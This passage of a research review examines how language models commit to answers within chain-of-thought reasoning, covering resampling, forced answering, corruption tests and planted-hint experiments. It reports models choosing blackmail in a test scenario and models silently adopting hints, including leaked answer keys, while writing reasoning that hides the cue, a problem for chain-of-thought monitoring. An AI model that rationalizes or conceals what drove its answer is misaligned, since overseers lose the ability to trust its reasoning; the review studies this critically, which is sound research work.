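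When the researchers inserted handwritten sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern, the rate of blackmail barely changed. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model produced at the same point had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating blackmail. In prefill experiments too, a handwritten insertion that has no effect is therefore weak evidence that the idea it expresses doesn't matter.

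Resampling also distinguishes sentences that cause an outcome from those that only reveal it. When Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview job applicants, 99% of responses containing "Therefore, the answer is no" gave "no" as the final answer. Macar and colleagues found that the sentence itself had very little effect, because the reasoning before it had already determined the answer.

### Committed failure and persistent uncertainty

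Failures can also differ in when they become predictable. Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Fail*, distinguish committed failure, in which a model locks onto a wrong path early, from persistent uncertainty, in which it never settles on a path. They took one response per question and measured the model's uncertainty from its next-token probabilities, for example by the gap between the two highest. They did not resample from points within a response.

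They trained a classifier to predict failure from the average and maximum uncertainty over the first 128, 256, 400, 512, 1,024 or 2,048 tokens, and another to predict it from the whole response. If one of the shorter stretches gave the better prediction, they called the failures committed and the best stretch the commitment point. If the whole response worked best, they called the failures persistent uncertainty. (This commitment point is different from the commitment boundary of Scalena and colleagues, after which the answer itself is stable.)

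Of 23 combinations of model and dataset, 14 showed the committed pattern and 9 the persistent one. Gemma4-31B on programming problems was one of the clearest committed cases, with a prediction score of 0.43 from the first 256 tokens and 0.37 from the full response. For Llama-3.1-8B on maths problems, the full response gave a higher prediction score than any shorter stretch. The same model could show either pattern depending on the dataset.

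The researchers report that their predictions held in 20 of the 23 cases, but this test is partly circular. They called a case committed when its best early score exceeded the full score, then counted all 14 positive differences as confirmation. Picking the best of several stretches also makes a positive difference more likely. The average gain was only 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1, and in most of the committed cases the confidence interval included zero.

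Even a reliable early signal would not show that the model had committed to an answer. Unusual uncertainty in the first 256 tokens may only mean that the question is hard, and averaging over a longer response can dilute that signal. To test for commitment, researchers would have to resample from the proposed commitment point and check whether the wrong answer recurs. The distinction matters in practice because a majority vote will confirm an error that the model repeats on every run, while disagreement between runs can reveal that the model is unsure.

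### Cost and temperature

The 2024 forking analysis used about a million tokens per response, which cost $2 with GPT-3.5. Ko and colleagues needed 4,047 hours on high-end graphics processors for 1,610 responses. Bigelow and colleagues showed in *Forking Fast* that smoothing the curves between forks and testing fewer positions can cut the computation to an eighth with little loss of accuracy. But smoothing did not help at the largest forks, and testing only every 16th token missed most of the forks.

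Limited access to models also restricts these experiments. Resampling from the middle of a response requires a prefill, which current Claude models do not allow. Thoria and colleagues could not test any Claude model because none exposed token probabilities. The token-level results therefore come mostly from small open models and older commercial ones.

The results also depend on temperature, which changes how often a model takes each branch. In a physics question from the GPT-3.5 experiment, the answer depended on whether the next digit was 9, with probability 0.54, or 8, with probability 0.29. At the standard temperature of 1, the 9 is about 1.9 times as likely as the 8. At 0.5, which squares the probabilities before rescaling them, it is about 3.5 times as likely. Greedy decoding always picks the 9. *Thought Anchors* used a temperature of 0.6, *Thought Branches* used 0.7 and *Forking Fast*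 used 1.0, so their effect sizes are not directly comparable. Bogdan and colleagues also chose questions on which the model's answers vary, which makes large effects easier to find than in ordinary use.

### Where the pivotal tokens lie

Pivotal tokens do not generally cluster at the start of a response. Bigelow and colleagues found that most change points in GPT-3.5's responses to HotpotQA and both sets of maths problems were near the middle. Early change points were most common when the model joined the last letters of names. That task also had many change points near the end, as did MMLU and AQuA. Some late change points came where the model first stated its answer, as in the physics question.

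Kim and No (2026) tested the opening token most directly, in *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*. They made Qwen2.5-7B start its solutions to school maths problems with its most likely first token or with less likely ones, down to the 20th. These tokens were usually words like "First", "Let" or "To". Accuracy was 87.7% with the top token, which had an average probability of 0.65, and 85.4% with the 20th, which had an average probability of about 0.00001. Varying the first token did make the later reasoning vary more in meaning. The accuracy results rule out a large overall drop in accuracy from an unusual first word, but an average over many questions could hide openings that help on some and hurt on others.

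*Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026) used the model's confidence to choose where to branch off new reasoning paths, and found that branching very early often lowered accuracy. On one set of competition problems, 83% of its branching points fell within or immediately after a key reasoning step, for instance in the middle of an equation.

The position of a pivotal token seems to depend on where the response first states something the answer relies on, such as a name, a factor or a plan. A reasoning-first response may not do this for dozens or hundreds of tokens, so opening with "Let" or "To" has little effect on the answer. We can't infer from this how much opening with "Yes" or "No" matters in an answer-first response, where the first token is the verdict.

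## Cutting short and corrupting the written reasoning

To test whether a model needs its written reasoning to reach its answer, which resampling cannot show, researchers either cut the reasoning short and force an answer, or corrupt it by inserting mistakes or meaningless text. If the answer stays the same, the model didn't need the removed or corrupted part to reach it.

### The original tests

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proposed tests that researchers still use. The team had a chat model with 175 billion parameters write 100 chains of thought for each question in eight multiple-choice sets. The chains averaged only four sentences. The team cut each chain short after one sentence, then after two, and so on, each time asking the model for its most likely answer. They recorded how often that answer matched the one it gave after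 the full chain.

If we plot this match rate against the share of the reasoning kept, the area above the curve measures how much the answer depended on the reasoning. An area of 0 means the model would have given the same answer at every cut.

In the second test, a base model rewrote one sentence of the reasoning to include a mistake, and the chat model continued from there. In one question, 30% of a population owned a television and 24% of those owners had at least four, so 7.2% of the population had at least four. When the altered sentence said 20% instead of 24%, the chat model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.

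| Task | Area above the curve, reasoning cut short | Area above the curve, mistake added | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra word problems (AQuA) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| Logic questions (LogiQA) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| Broad exam questions (MMLU) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| Completing a text (HellaSwag) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
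| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59% | 63% |
| Elementary science (OpenBookQA) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
| Harder school science (ARC Challenge) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88% | 90% |
| Easier school science (ARC Easy) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

Reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on the three science tests and more than 60% of the time on the algebra problems. Without reasoning, the model did best on the science questions, so much of this difference may reflect how easy they were. On the logic questions, reasoning changed many answers but raised accuracy by only one point, so many of the changes must have replaced a right answer or swapped one wrong answer for another.

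On all eight tasks, adding a mistake affected the answer more than cutting the reasoning short did. Later text therefore sometimes changed an answer that the model could already give. Chance may explain part of this difference, because the model resampled the rest of its reasoning after the mistake and could have reached a different answer even without it.

Lanham and colleagues also replaced the chain with rows of dots, up to the length of the longest chain for that question. The dots did not raise accuracy, which agrees with the earlier result for LaMDA. Paraphrasing the chain left accuracy about the same, which suggests that the benefit of reasoning did not depend on its exact wording.

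Later papers use the dots instead to test whether the model needs its reasoning at all. *CASE* (2026) replaces the whole chain with an ellipsis and counts how many answers change, treating a high count as a sign that the model relied on its reasoning. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) does the same, using a single ellipsis because earlier work found repeated filler less reliable. Both tests are close to forcing an answer before the first sentence of reasoning, and neither shows when an answer settles within it.

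On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of the 175-billion-parameter one. On addition problems, it changed fewer answers as models got larger and sums got shorter. Lanham and colleagues concluded that larger models often reason less faithfully. However, a larger model may be able to add two numbers in one forward pass. If it then writes out the addition, it doesn't need the steps to get the answer, but they may still describe a correct way to reach it. The researchers note that reasoning written after the answer is settled can be faithful.

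### The last change of answer

Reasoning models write much longer chains, which leaves more room for an answer to settle before the end. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, applied forced answering after every sentence of such chains. They closed the thinking at that point, supplied the beginning of an answer and recorded how the model completed it. This produced a series of forced answers A₀, A₁, … Aₙ, where A₀ comes before any reasoning. They defined commitment by the last change in this series:

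t* = max { i : Aᵢ ≠ Aᵢ₊₁ }

From sentence t* + 1 onwards, the forced answer stays the same.

The forced answers of Qwen3-4B, a small open reasoning model, changed in only 32% of queries, an average across four very different tasks. The table shows the share of the model's responses with at least one change, before and after the researchers smoothed the series of answers to ignore changes that lasted only a few sentences.

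| Task | Any change | Any lasting change |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a software tool from a list | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| Multiple-choice questions | 41.4% | 33.0% |
| Writing a search query | 46.5% | 37.0% |
| Maths questions with a numerical answer | 80.6% | 76.5% |

The paper's title describes tool selection well, but it is a poor description of the maths results. Qwen3-4B's forced answer changed at some point in about four out of five maths questions. Removing all the reasoning lowered accuracy by 60 percentage points in maths and by about 15 on the multiple-choice questions.

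A stable answer can also be wrong. When Datta and colleagues used Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test across many subjects, the smoothed answer never changed in 49% of responses. Overall accuracy was only 5.2%, so most of the stable answers must have been wrong. The model may have kept its first guess because its reasoning never produced a better one.

After the last change, Qwen3-4B wrote another 760 tokens on average. This figure seems to come from the smoothed series, with each task weighted equally. Without smoothing, the same average is about 550. The 760 figure also appears to include only responses with a change, so its tool-selection part comes from about a dozen responses.

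*Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) identifies the earliest step at which a trial answer matches the final one. In five models, 41 to 52% of the reasoning tokens came after that step. But a model can reach its final answer, abandon it and return to it later. This measure then counts the reasoning in between as redundant, even though the answer was still changing.

### The commitment boundary

A series of answers does not show how strongly the model favoured each one. Scalena and colleagues therefore tracked probabilities. Let pᵢ be the probability that the model gives to the first token of its eventual answer when it has to answer after sentence i. (The main text of their paper describes pᵢ more loosely, as confidence in any answer.) The commitment boundary is the sentence that raises this probability most:

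Δᵢ = pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁

i* = argmaxᵢ Δᵢ

In 3,119 responses by gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, to competition maths problems, the largest rise in confidence was typically 4.6 times the second-largest (the median ratio). This gap is evidence that commitment is sudden. The formula alone can't show that, because every response has a largest rise, even if its confidence grows almost evenly.

The location of the boundary depended mostly on the model. Gemma 4 26B reached it after 13 to 23% of its reasoning tokens, depending on the task, and gpt-oss-20b after 43 to 68%. In both models, a large part of the reasoning came after the boundary.

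Scalena and colleagues excluded problems that the model solved without reasoning, as well as responses in which reasoning raised its confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5. Their results therefore don't show how often an answer is settled from the start. Requiring a total rise of at least 0.5 also makes a large single jump in confidence more likely.

Before the boundary, gpt-oss-20b often favoured a different answer, giving it an average probability of 0.69, and later dropped it. On the maths problems, responses with such a temporary answer were more than twice as long as those that went directly to the final one (688 tokens against 306). The same temporary answers tended to recur when the model solved a problem again, so many of them were probably due to the problem and not just chance. Words such as "Wait" and "But" opened sentences about as often after the boundary as before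 it, so a reader could not use them to tell whether the answer was still open.

A model's confidence can rise suddenly because it has nearly finished a calculation, rather than because it has made a decision that it will then rationalize. For example, a model solving 3x + 5 = 17 may be unable to give the answer reliably until it writes 3x = 12, and almost certain of it after that line. The boundary would then fall at that line, and the later text might be a genuine check that found no mistake.

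To compare the reasoning on either side of the boundary, the researchers changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to hard competition problems. They raised or lowered each one by up to 5, then forced the model to answer. The table shows the share of answers that stayed the same.

| Share of numbers changed | Changes before the boundary | Changes after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
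| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The reasoning before the boundary clearly mattered, but the comparison favours the later text. When the researchers changed numbers before the boundary, they also removed everything after it, but when they changed numbers after it, they kept the whole chain, including the undamaged calculation that had produced the answer. A fairer test would keep the full chain in both cases.

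Scalena and colleagues call the later reasoning epiphenomenal, meaning that it accompanies the answer without affecting it. Yet changing half of its numbers altered 28% of the answers, so different text in the same place could change an answer even though the original text had not. The researchers also caution that this reasoning may have uses that forced answering doesn't measure, such as helping with follow-up questions.

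### When free continuation succeeds and forced answering fails

Wang and Zhu (2026), in *The Detection–Extraction Gap*, compared forcing a model to answer with letting it continue. They cut each reasoning trace at 10% intervals, from 10% to 90% of its length. From each cut, they generated eight free continuations and one forced answer. For models in thinking mode, they defined the commitment point as the first cut from which at least six of the eight continuations were correct.

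The paper tested Qwen3-32B on 500 competition maths problems. At the 10% cut, the model met this standard on 75% of the problems according to the detailed results, or 70% according to the main text, but only 34% of its forced answers were correct. GPT-OSS-120B, a larger OpenAI model, met the standard on 92% of the problems, and 22% of its forced answers were correct. According to the paper's summary, forced answering failed in 42% of the cases where free continuation worked. For Qwen3-32B, however, the 208 failures the paper analyses are 42% of all 500 problems, and more than half of those that met the standard.

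One problem asked for the sum 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … + 99 − 100, which is −50. All eight continuations from the 10% cut were correct, but the forced answer was 50. Another problem defined f(x) = 2ˣ and asked for the square root of f(f(f(f(1)))), which is 256. All eight continuations were again correct, but the forced answer was 4, which is f(f(1)), the value after two of the four nested steps.

Wang and Zhu conclude that the model's state already contains the answer and that the demand for an immediate answer fails to extract it. They support this with an inequality. If P_free is the distribution of answers after free continuation and P_forced is the distribution after forcing, then

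P_free(correct) − P_forced(correct) ≤ d_TV(P_free, P_forced)

Here d_TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any set of answers. The inequality is true by definition, because the correct answer alone is one such set. It doesn't explain why the distributions differ. One obvious reason is that a model continuing freely has the rest of its reasoning time, and may use it to solve the problem.

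Several of Wang and Zhu's own results support this simpler explanation. On the problems that Qwen3-32B could solve, a majority vote over eight fresh attempts was right 87.6% of the time, compared with 89.0% for continuations from the 10% cut. In a smaller sample, the continuations averaged 2,276 tokens, slightly more than the 2,163 tokens of reasoning that the cut had removed. Replacing 30% of the tokens before the cut with random ones lowered success by only 2.8 points. We would expect such a small drop if the model barely needed the prefix, though Wang and Zhu also see it as a sign that the answer is deeply embedded there. The model is good at these problems, so the right answer was predictable whether or not the model had computed it before the cut.

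They report a different pattern on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. There, a vote among eight fresh attempts scored 14 to 20 points lower than their method based on continuations, which suggests that the early reasoning helped. But this would put the vote well below the accuracy of a single full response, which is surprising for a majority vote, so the two conditions may have differed in some other way.

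Forced answering can still underestimate what a model is able to state. In a test on 100 problems, Qwen3-32B's accuracy at the 10% cut ranged from 5% to 41%, depending on how researchers worded the start of the answer, so some of the gap comes from the wording. In another sample, forced accuracy rose as the model wrote more, from 32% at a 2% cut to 91% at a 50% cut, which is consistent with the model still calculating its answer.

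Qwen3-32B's free continuations succeeded 81% of the time from the halfway point, but only 68% from the 90% cut. Wang and Zhu suggest that later reasoning disturbs answers that were already right. In 29 problems that Qwen3-8B got right when stopped early but wrong in full, they found that the full responses had reached the correct answer before ending on a wrong one. But the chance of ending on the correct answer is a martingale, so gains in some responses should balance losses in others. The average decline more likely comes from their limit on the length of continuations, which was twice the length of the remaining reasoning and so left little room near the end.

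### Stopping the reasoning early

If the reasoning after commitment is redundant, a program should be able to stop there without losing accuracy. The simplest method is to accept the first forced answer. In tests by Wang and Zhu, this lowered accuracy on competition maths by 41 to 62 points. The method does not wait for the answer to become stable, so it often accepts an intermediate result.

Datta and colleagues trained a probe to predict when Qwen3-4B's answer had settled. On maths questions, stopping when the probe predicted this could save 502 tokens per response, about a quarter of the total, while lowering the score by 1.3 points. Saving 1,048 tokens lowered the score by 19 points. Yet in responses where the answer changed, about half of the tokens came after the last lasting change. Those tokens can be identified as redundant only in hindsight, because nobody knows partway through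 a response whether the answer will change again.

Scalena and colleagues got similar results from a probe for the commitment boundary in gpt-oss-20b. On competition maths, stopping after five signals in a row kept 98% of the full accuracy and saved 26% of the tokens. Stopping at the first signal saved 39%, but kept only 89% of the accuracy. On logic puzzles, accuracy fell from 97% to 86%.

Wang and Zhu avoided forced answers by stopping the main response once enough free continuations agreed. On maths, the version of their method that used less computation shortened the main response by 68 to 73% without reducing accuracy. But it generated about four to five times as many tokens in total as a single ordinary response. The method saves time if a computer can generate the continuations in parallel, but it doesn't show that the model could have answered without the remaining reasoning, because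 that reasoning took place in the continuations.

### Corruption tests can measure where the answer is written

Many chains of thought end with a sentence such as "The answer is 24". Damaging that sentence may change the model's response only because the model would have copied the number from it. Lanham and colleagues noted in 2023 that their model nearly always stated its answer in the final steps. They therefore did not paraphrase whole chains, because the paraphrase would still have stated the answer and trivially led the model to it.

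Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, measured this effect with worked solutions to school maths problems. He changed the numbers and operations in the first, middle or last third of each solution and asked Qwen2.5-3B for the answer. Changes to the first or middle third made almost no difference, while changes to the last third lowered accuracy by 76 points. After he removed only the sentence that stated the answer, changes to the last third lowered accuracy by 4 points. Without this control, the model would have seemed to depend heavily on the last steps of the calculation.

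In another experiment, Garcia varied the reasoning and the stated answer separately. The table gives Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on 300 problems per condition.

| Reasoning | Correct answer stated at the end | Wrong answer stated at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100% | 40% |
| Corrupted | 95% | 2% |

The stated answer mattered much more than the reasoning before it. When the final sentence was wrong, correct reasoning still raised accuracy from 2% to 40%.

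When correct reasoning ended with a wrong answer, the largest model was much less likely than the smaller ones to give that answer. Qwen2.5-32B gave it only 1% of the time, compared with 30% for Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters, and 100% for Qwen2.5-7B in one version of the test. The versions differed slightly, so the figures aren't exactly comparable, but they suggest that results from small models could exaggerate the problem for larger ones.

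The position of the wrong answer also mattered. When Garcia moved it from the end of the reasoning to a heading above the question, Qwen2.5-7B followed it in 2% of cases, down from 59%. But the heading was part of the prompt, so this result doesn't show how much a verdict at the start of the model's own response influences the model.

This confound affects some corruption tests more than others. In the mistake test by Lanham and colleagues, the model rewrote everything after the mistake, including the stated answer, so no old answer remained to copy. Tests that cut the reasoning short are more exposed to the confound because they remove the final sentence first. The test by Scalena and colleagues, which changes numbers in the reasoning, may be affected too. If the later reasoning repeats the answer several times, changing 20% of its numbers will usually leave some copies intact.

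Garcia also tested whether small models settle on an answer early when they write their own solutions. He made them answer after each step on 200 school maths problems. Qwen2.5-3B was right on 1.5% of problems before any reasoning, 2% after one step, 14% after two, 27% after three, and 56% after the full solution. Of the answers it eventually got right, only 3.5% were already right after the first step, compared with 4.1% for Qwen2.5-7B.

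For these models, the first step almost never produced the right answer. But the test counts only correct answers, so it can't rule out that a model settled on a wrong answer at once and kept it. Forced answering may also have missed some correct answers that the model could have given if prompted with different wording.

### One response with four commitment times

Suppose a model writes ten sentences of equal length to decide whether 9677 is prime. At first it leans towards "not prime". By sentence 3 it has ruled out several small primes as factors. In sentence 4 it wrongly claims that 13 is a factor, and it corrects this in sentence 5. It finishes the divisions in sentence 8, checks one of them, and answers "prime". The invented numbers below give the probability that the model says "prime" if it has to answer immediately, and the share of continuations that end on "prime" if it can keep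 writing.

| Sentences written | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced answer | 20% | 25% | 35% | 55% | 30% | 55% | 58% | 60% | 97% | 98% | 99% |
| Free continuation | 90% | 90% | 91% | 92% | 80% | 93% | 94% | 95% | 99% | 99% | 100% |

The measures from the four studies put commitment at four different points:

| Measure | Rule | Commitment time |
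|---|---|---|
| Wang and Zhu | First tested cut from which at least 75% of free continuations are correct | 10% |
| *Stop When Reasoning Converges* | First forced answer that matches the final one | 30% |
| Datta and colleagues | Last change in the forced answer | 50% |
| Scalena and colleagues | Largest rise in the probability of the final answer | 80% |

At 10%, the model is already likely to reach its final answer, but it would answer incorrectly if forced to answer then. The forced answer is first correct at 30%, but it switches back one sentence later. It is stable from 50%, although the model still gives "not prime" a 45% chance. The model becomes confident only at 80%, after it has finished the divisions. Garcia's test would not count this response as an early commitment, because the forced answer is still "not prime" after the first sentence.

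Small changes to a rule can also change the result. If an answer has to hold for three sentences in a row before it counts, the last change in this example moves from 50% to 70%. These times don't show whether later text could still change the answer. If someone replaced the last of the ten sentences with "9677 is not prime", a small model might still follow it.

Published estimates also disagree because the studies select different responses. Scalena and colleagues excluded questions that a model could answer correctly without reasoning, while Datta and colleagues included them, which greatly lowered the share of queries with a change. The studies also use different reference answers. Wang and Zhu measure when a correct answer becomes likely, whereas the other three rules in the table use the model's final answer, whether right or wrong.

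Finally, a commitment time given as a percentage depends on how long the model keeps writing afterwards. Datta and colleagues found that in maths responses where gpt-oss-20b's smoothed answer changed, 28% of the reasoning came after the last change at medium reasoning effort and 52% at high effort. The amount of text after that change tripled, from 467 to 1,438 tokens. A model that checks its work for longer will seem to commit earlier even if it needs just as many tokens to find the answer. The early boundary in Gemma 4 could therefore mean that it finds answers sooner than gpt-oss-20b, or only that it writes more after finding them.

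## Planted hints: does the reasoning defend an answer chosen for other reasons?

Cutting or corrupting a chain of thought tests whether the answer depends on that text, but doesn't reveal what else influenced the answer. In a hint experiment, researchers introduce a known influence by asking a multiple-choice question once without a cue and once with one, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". If the model answers A without the cue and B with it, the cue probably caused the change. The researchers then check whether the reasoning mentions the cue.

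Reasoning that argues for B without mentioning the professor gives an incomplete account of why the model chose B. The model may have settled on B when it read the hint and then written a defence. But the hint could also have pushed the reasoning slightly towards B at each step, or led the model to pick B at the end of a calculation that had failed to produce an answer.

### The first hint experiments

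Turpin and colleagues introduced this design in 2023. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts that they biased prompts, for instance by giving the answers in the worked examples a positional pattern or by attributing an answer to an authority. This shifted the models' answers on several tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning problems, and the reasoning never mentioned the bias.

*The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* describes the result from Turpin and colleagues as evidence against a simple causal picture, in which the question affects the answer only through the reasoning. They compared similar prompts that led to different answers, and no chain of thought mentioned the biasing feature, so they held the reasoning approximately constant. This approximation is loose, because an argument for B differs from an argument for A even if neither mentions the bias. The bias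 may therefore have changed the reasoning, which then changed the answer.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that influenced its answer in 25% of cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity alone doesn't explain the omissions.

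### Disclosure in newer models

Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. The five hints that consisted of added text made a model switch to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases. The table shows how often the reasoning in those cases disclosed the hint, according to two classifiers. One, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The other counted any matching phrase as disclosure and sent only unclear cases to a panel of models.

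| Hint | Claude Sonnet 4 | Phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unauthorized access to the answer key revealed this answer | 79.4% | 88.4% |

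Overall, Claude Sonnet 4 found disclosure in 69.7% of cases, and the other method found it in 82.6%. The gap is widest for the professor's opinion, which models often mentioned without clearly relying on it.

Disclosure rates, as judged by Claude Sonnet 4, ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice the figure from Chen and colleagues. Young suggests that the rate was higher because his hints were more explicit and the judge applied a broader definition, and that the model may also have changed. The 25% and 39% from 2025 therefore depend on the hints and judges used, and are not general rates for reasoning models.

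The result also depends on which text the researchers read. A keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of thinking traces, compared with 28.6% of visible answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) examined 10,506 responses that chose the hinted answer over the correct one. The hint appeared only in the thinking in 55.4% of them, and nowhere in 11.8%. A visible explanation can therefore look like a rationalization even when the model discussed the hint in its thinking.

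Medical questions gave a similar result. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (Linzmayer and Elhadad, 2026) compared a bare assertion of a wrong answer with fabricated clinical evidence for it. GPT-5.4 chose the wrong option 49% of the time after the assertion and 21% after the evidence. In a subset of 1,153 questions, 87% of its visible responses did not mention the assertion, and 61% of those gave the asserted answer. OpenAI withholds GPT-5.4's full reasoning, so the researchers could not check whether the assertion appeared there. With gpt-oss-120b, whose reasoning is available, the response left out the assertion 93% of the time, but the reasoning left out the cue, whether assertion or evidence, only 2 to 6% of the time.

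Dhoot and Hao (2026), in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, tested 11 models on questions they could usually answer. They measured how often each model followed a simple hint to a wrong option without mentioning the hint, then subtracted how often it picked that option with no hint. The difference ranged from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b to 38 for GPT-5.5. Each model answered only 60 questions, and for closed models such as GPT-5.5, the full reasoning may mention the hint even when the text the provider releases does not. Still, hints that go unmentioned clearly influence the answers of some 2026 models.

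### Contradictory answers without a hint

Models can also contradict themselves when nobody has planted a cue. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) wrote 4,834 pairs of yes/no questions that compare the same two things in opposite orders. One pair asks whether the Ajay River is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat, and whether the salt flat is south of the river. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered "no" to the first question in 198 of 200 responses. This is correct, since the river is in India and the salt flat is in Argentina, and one response gave that reason. But Gemini also answered "no" to the reversed question in 126 of 200 responses. In one of these, it argued that "south of" is meaningless for places on different continents.

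The researchers sampled ten responses to each question. They counted a pair as unfaithful if accuracy on its two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points, the model leaned towards "yes" or "no" by at least 5 points across all questions of that type, and the correct answer to the question it got right less often went against this lean. The table gives the share of unfaithful pairs for some of the models.

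| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, without chat training | 3.25% |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 2.09% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.45% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with up to 1,024 tokens of thinking | 0.04% |

These results are for models from 2024 and 2025. The last two percentages represent seven pairs and two pairs. More thinking did not always help. When Arcuschin and colleagues raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's thinking limit to 64,000 tokens, its rate went up slightly. It invented reasons to answer "yes" or "no" to some questions it had previously declined for lack of information.

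The researchers believe that a model often starts with a bias towards "yes" or "no" and then finds facts to suit it. For example, models gave different release dates for the same film depending on the order of the names in the question. Probes could also partly detect the bias from activations before the reasoning began. However, the researchers acknowledge that they have not established the direction of causation. The order of the names might instead change which facts a model recalls, and those facts might then determine the answer. Either way, the answer is more predictable if a probe can detect the bias in advance.

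The percentages are not estimates of how often models rationalize. If a model always defends a "no" that it chose in advance, it will still answer one of the two questions correctly, and nothing in that response will look wrong. The test also misses any rationalization that doesn't produce a strong contradiction over many responses.

### Probes for hint-driven answers

A model's activations may reveal a hint's influence even when its reasoning doesn't mention the hint. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, looked for this influence in Qwen3-8B with thinking on, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-4B. They used four sets of multiple-choice questions and three hints: an expert's opinion, an answer marked as correct in an XML tag, and an earlier answer placed in the model's own turn.

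They called a response motivated if the model switched to the hinted option, resistant if it kept its original answer, and aligned if it chose the hinted option both with and without the hint. For the expert and XML hints, they excluded responses whose reasoning contained the words "hint", "expert" or "metadata".

Before the model had written any reasoning, a probe could predict which responses would be motivated, with an average AUC of 0.65 to 0.82 depending on the model, dataset and hint. The researchers also trained probes to distinguish motivated from aligned responses, and compared them with GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model that read the prompt, reasoning and answer. Probes applied before the reasoning did about as well as GPT-5-nano. Probes applied after the reasoning did better than GPT-5-nano, by a wide margin for Qwen and Gemma and a smaller one for Llama.

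Mirtaheri and Belkin suggest that the model may commit to the hinted answer early and then justify it, but the early probe could work without such a commitment. A model that is unsure of its own answer is probably easier to sway, and the probe may detect that uncertainty. To distinguish motivated from aligned responses, the probe could detect whether the hint matches the option the model already prefers. Either signal would help predict the hint's effect before the model had adopted the hinted answer.

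The comparison with GPT-5-nano is also weak evidence of how much a better reader could learn from the text. The probes were trained on labelled examples from the same model, dataset and hint, whereas GPT-5-nano had only instructions. In the medical study by Linzmayer and Elhadad, another small model, GPT-4.1-mini, caught 78% of the corrupted decisions with 5% false alarms when it read an open model's reasoning and had guidance on what corrupted reasoning looks like.

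Mirtaheri and Belkin also trained probes to identify the hinted option. In one test with Qwen3-8B and the expert hint, probe accuracy was 99% at the start of the reasoning, fell close to the 25% expected from guessing midway through, and rose to 95% near the end. The model seems to use the hint again just before it answers. But probe accuracy at the end was high even when Qwen and Gemma had not followed the hint, so finding the hinted option in the activations does not mean that the hint determined the answer.

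### When an undisclosed hint takes effect

To test how much of a hint's influence is carried by the reasoning text, Macar and colleagues moved the reasoning to a prompt without the hint. They used 40 responses in which a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model had adopted the hint, a professor's wrong answer, without mentioning the professor. They cut each chain of thought after every sentence, placed the text before each cut under the question without the hint, and sampled 100 continuations. The model gave the hinted answer more often as the transplanted text got longer, usually without a sudden jump at any one sentence. Across all their responses, the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the prompt contained a hint.

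The earlier essay *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* explains how nudged reasoning works: a model repeatedly chooses what to recall or consider next, and hidden information can bias many of those choices while each step still sounds plausible.

Linzmayer and Elhadad applied the method to the same DeepSeek model on medical questions, with 20 silent responses for each kind of cue. The median response reached a 50% chance of giving the wrong answer 35% of the way through its reasoning when the cue was fabricated evidence, and 72% of the way through when it was a bare assertion. Evidence gives the model something to reason about, while an assertion may have its largest effect when the model chooses an answer.

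Both studies selected responses that ended on the hinted answer, so the curves had to rise at some point, just as the average potential rises among responses selected for being correct. Linzmayer and Elhadad note that they had no matching responses without a cue, and that some of the late rise may reflect ordinary late commitment. The difference between the two kinds of cue is more informative because they selected both groups the same way.

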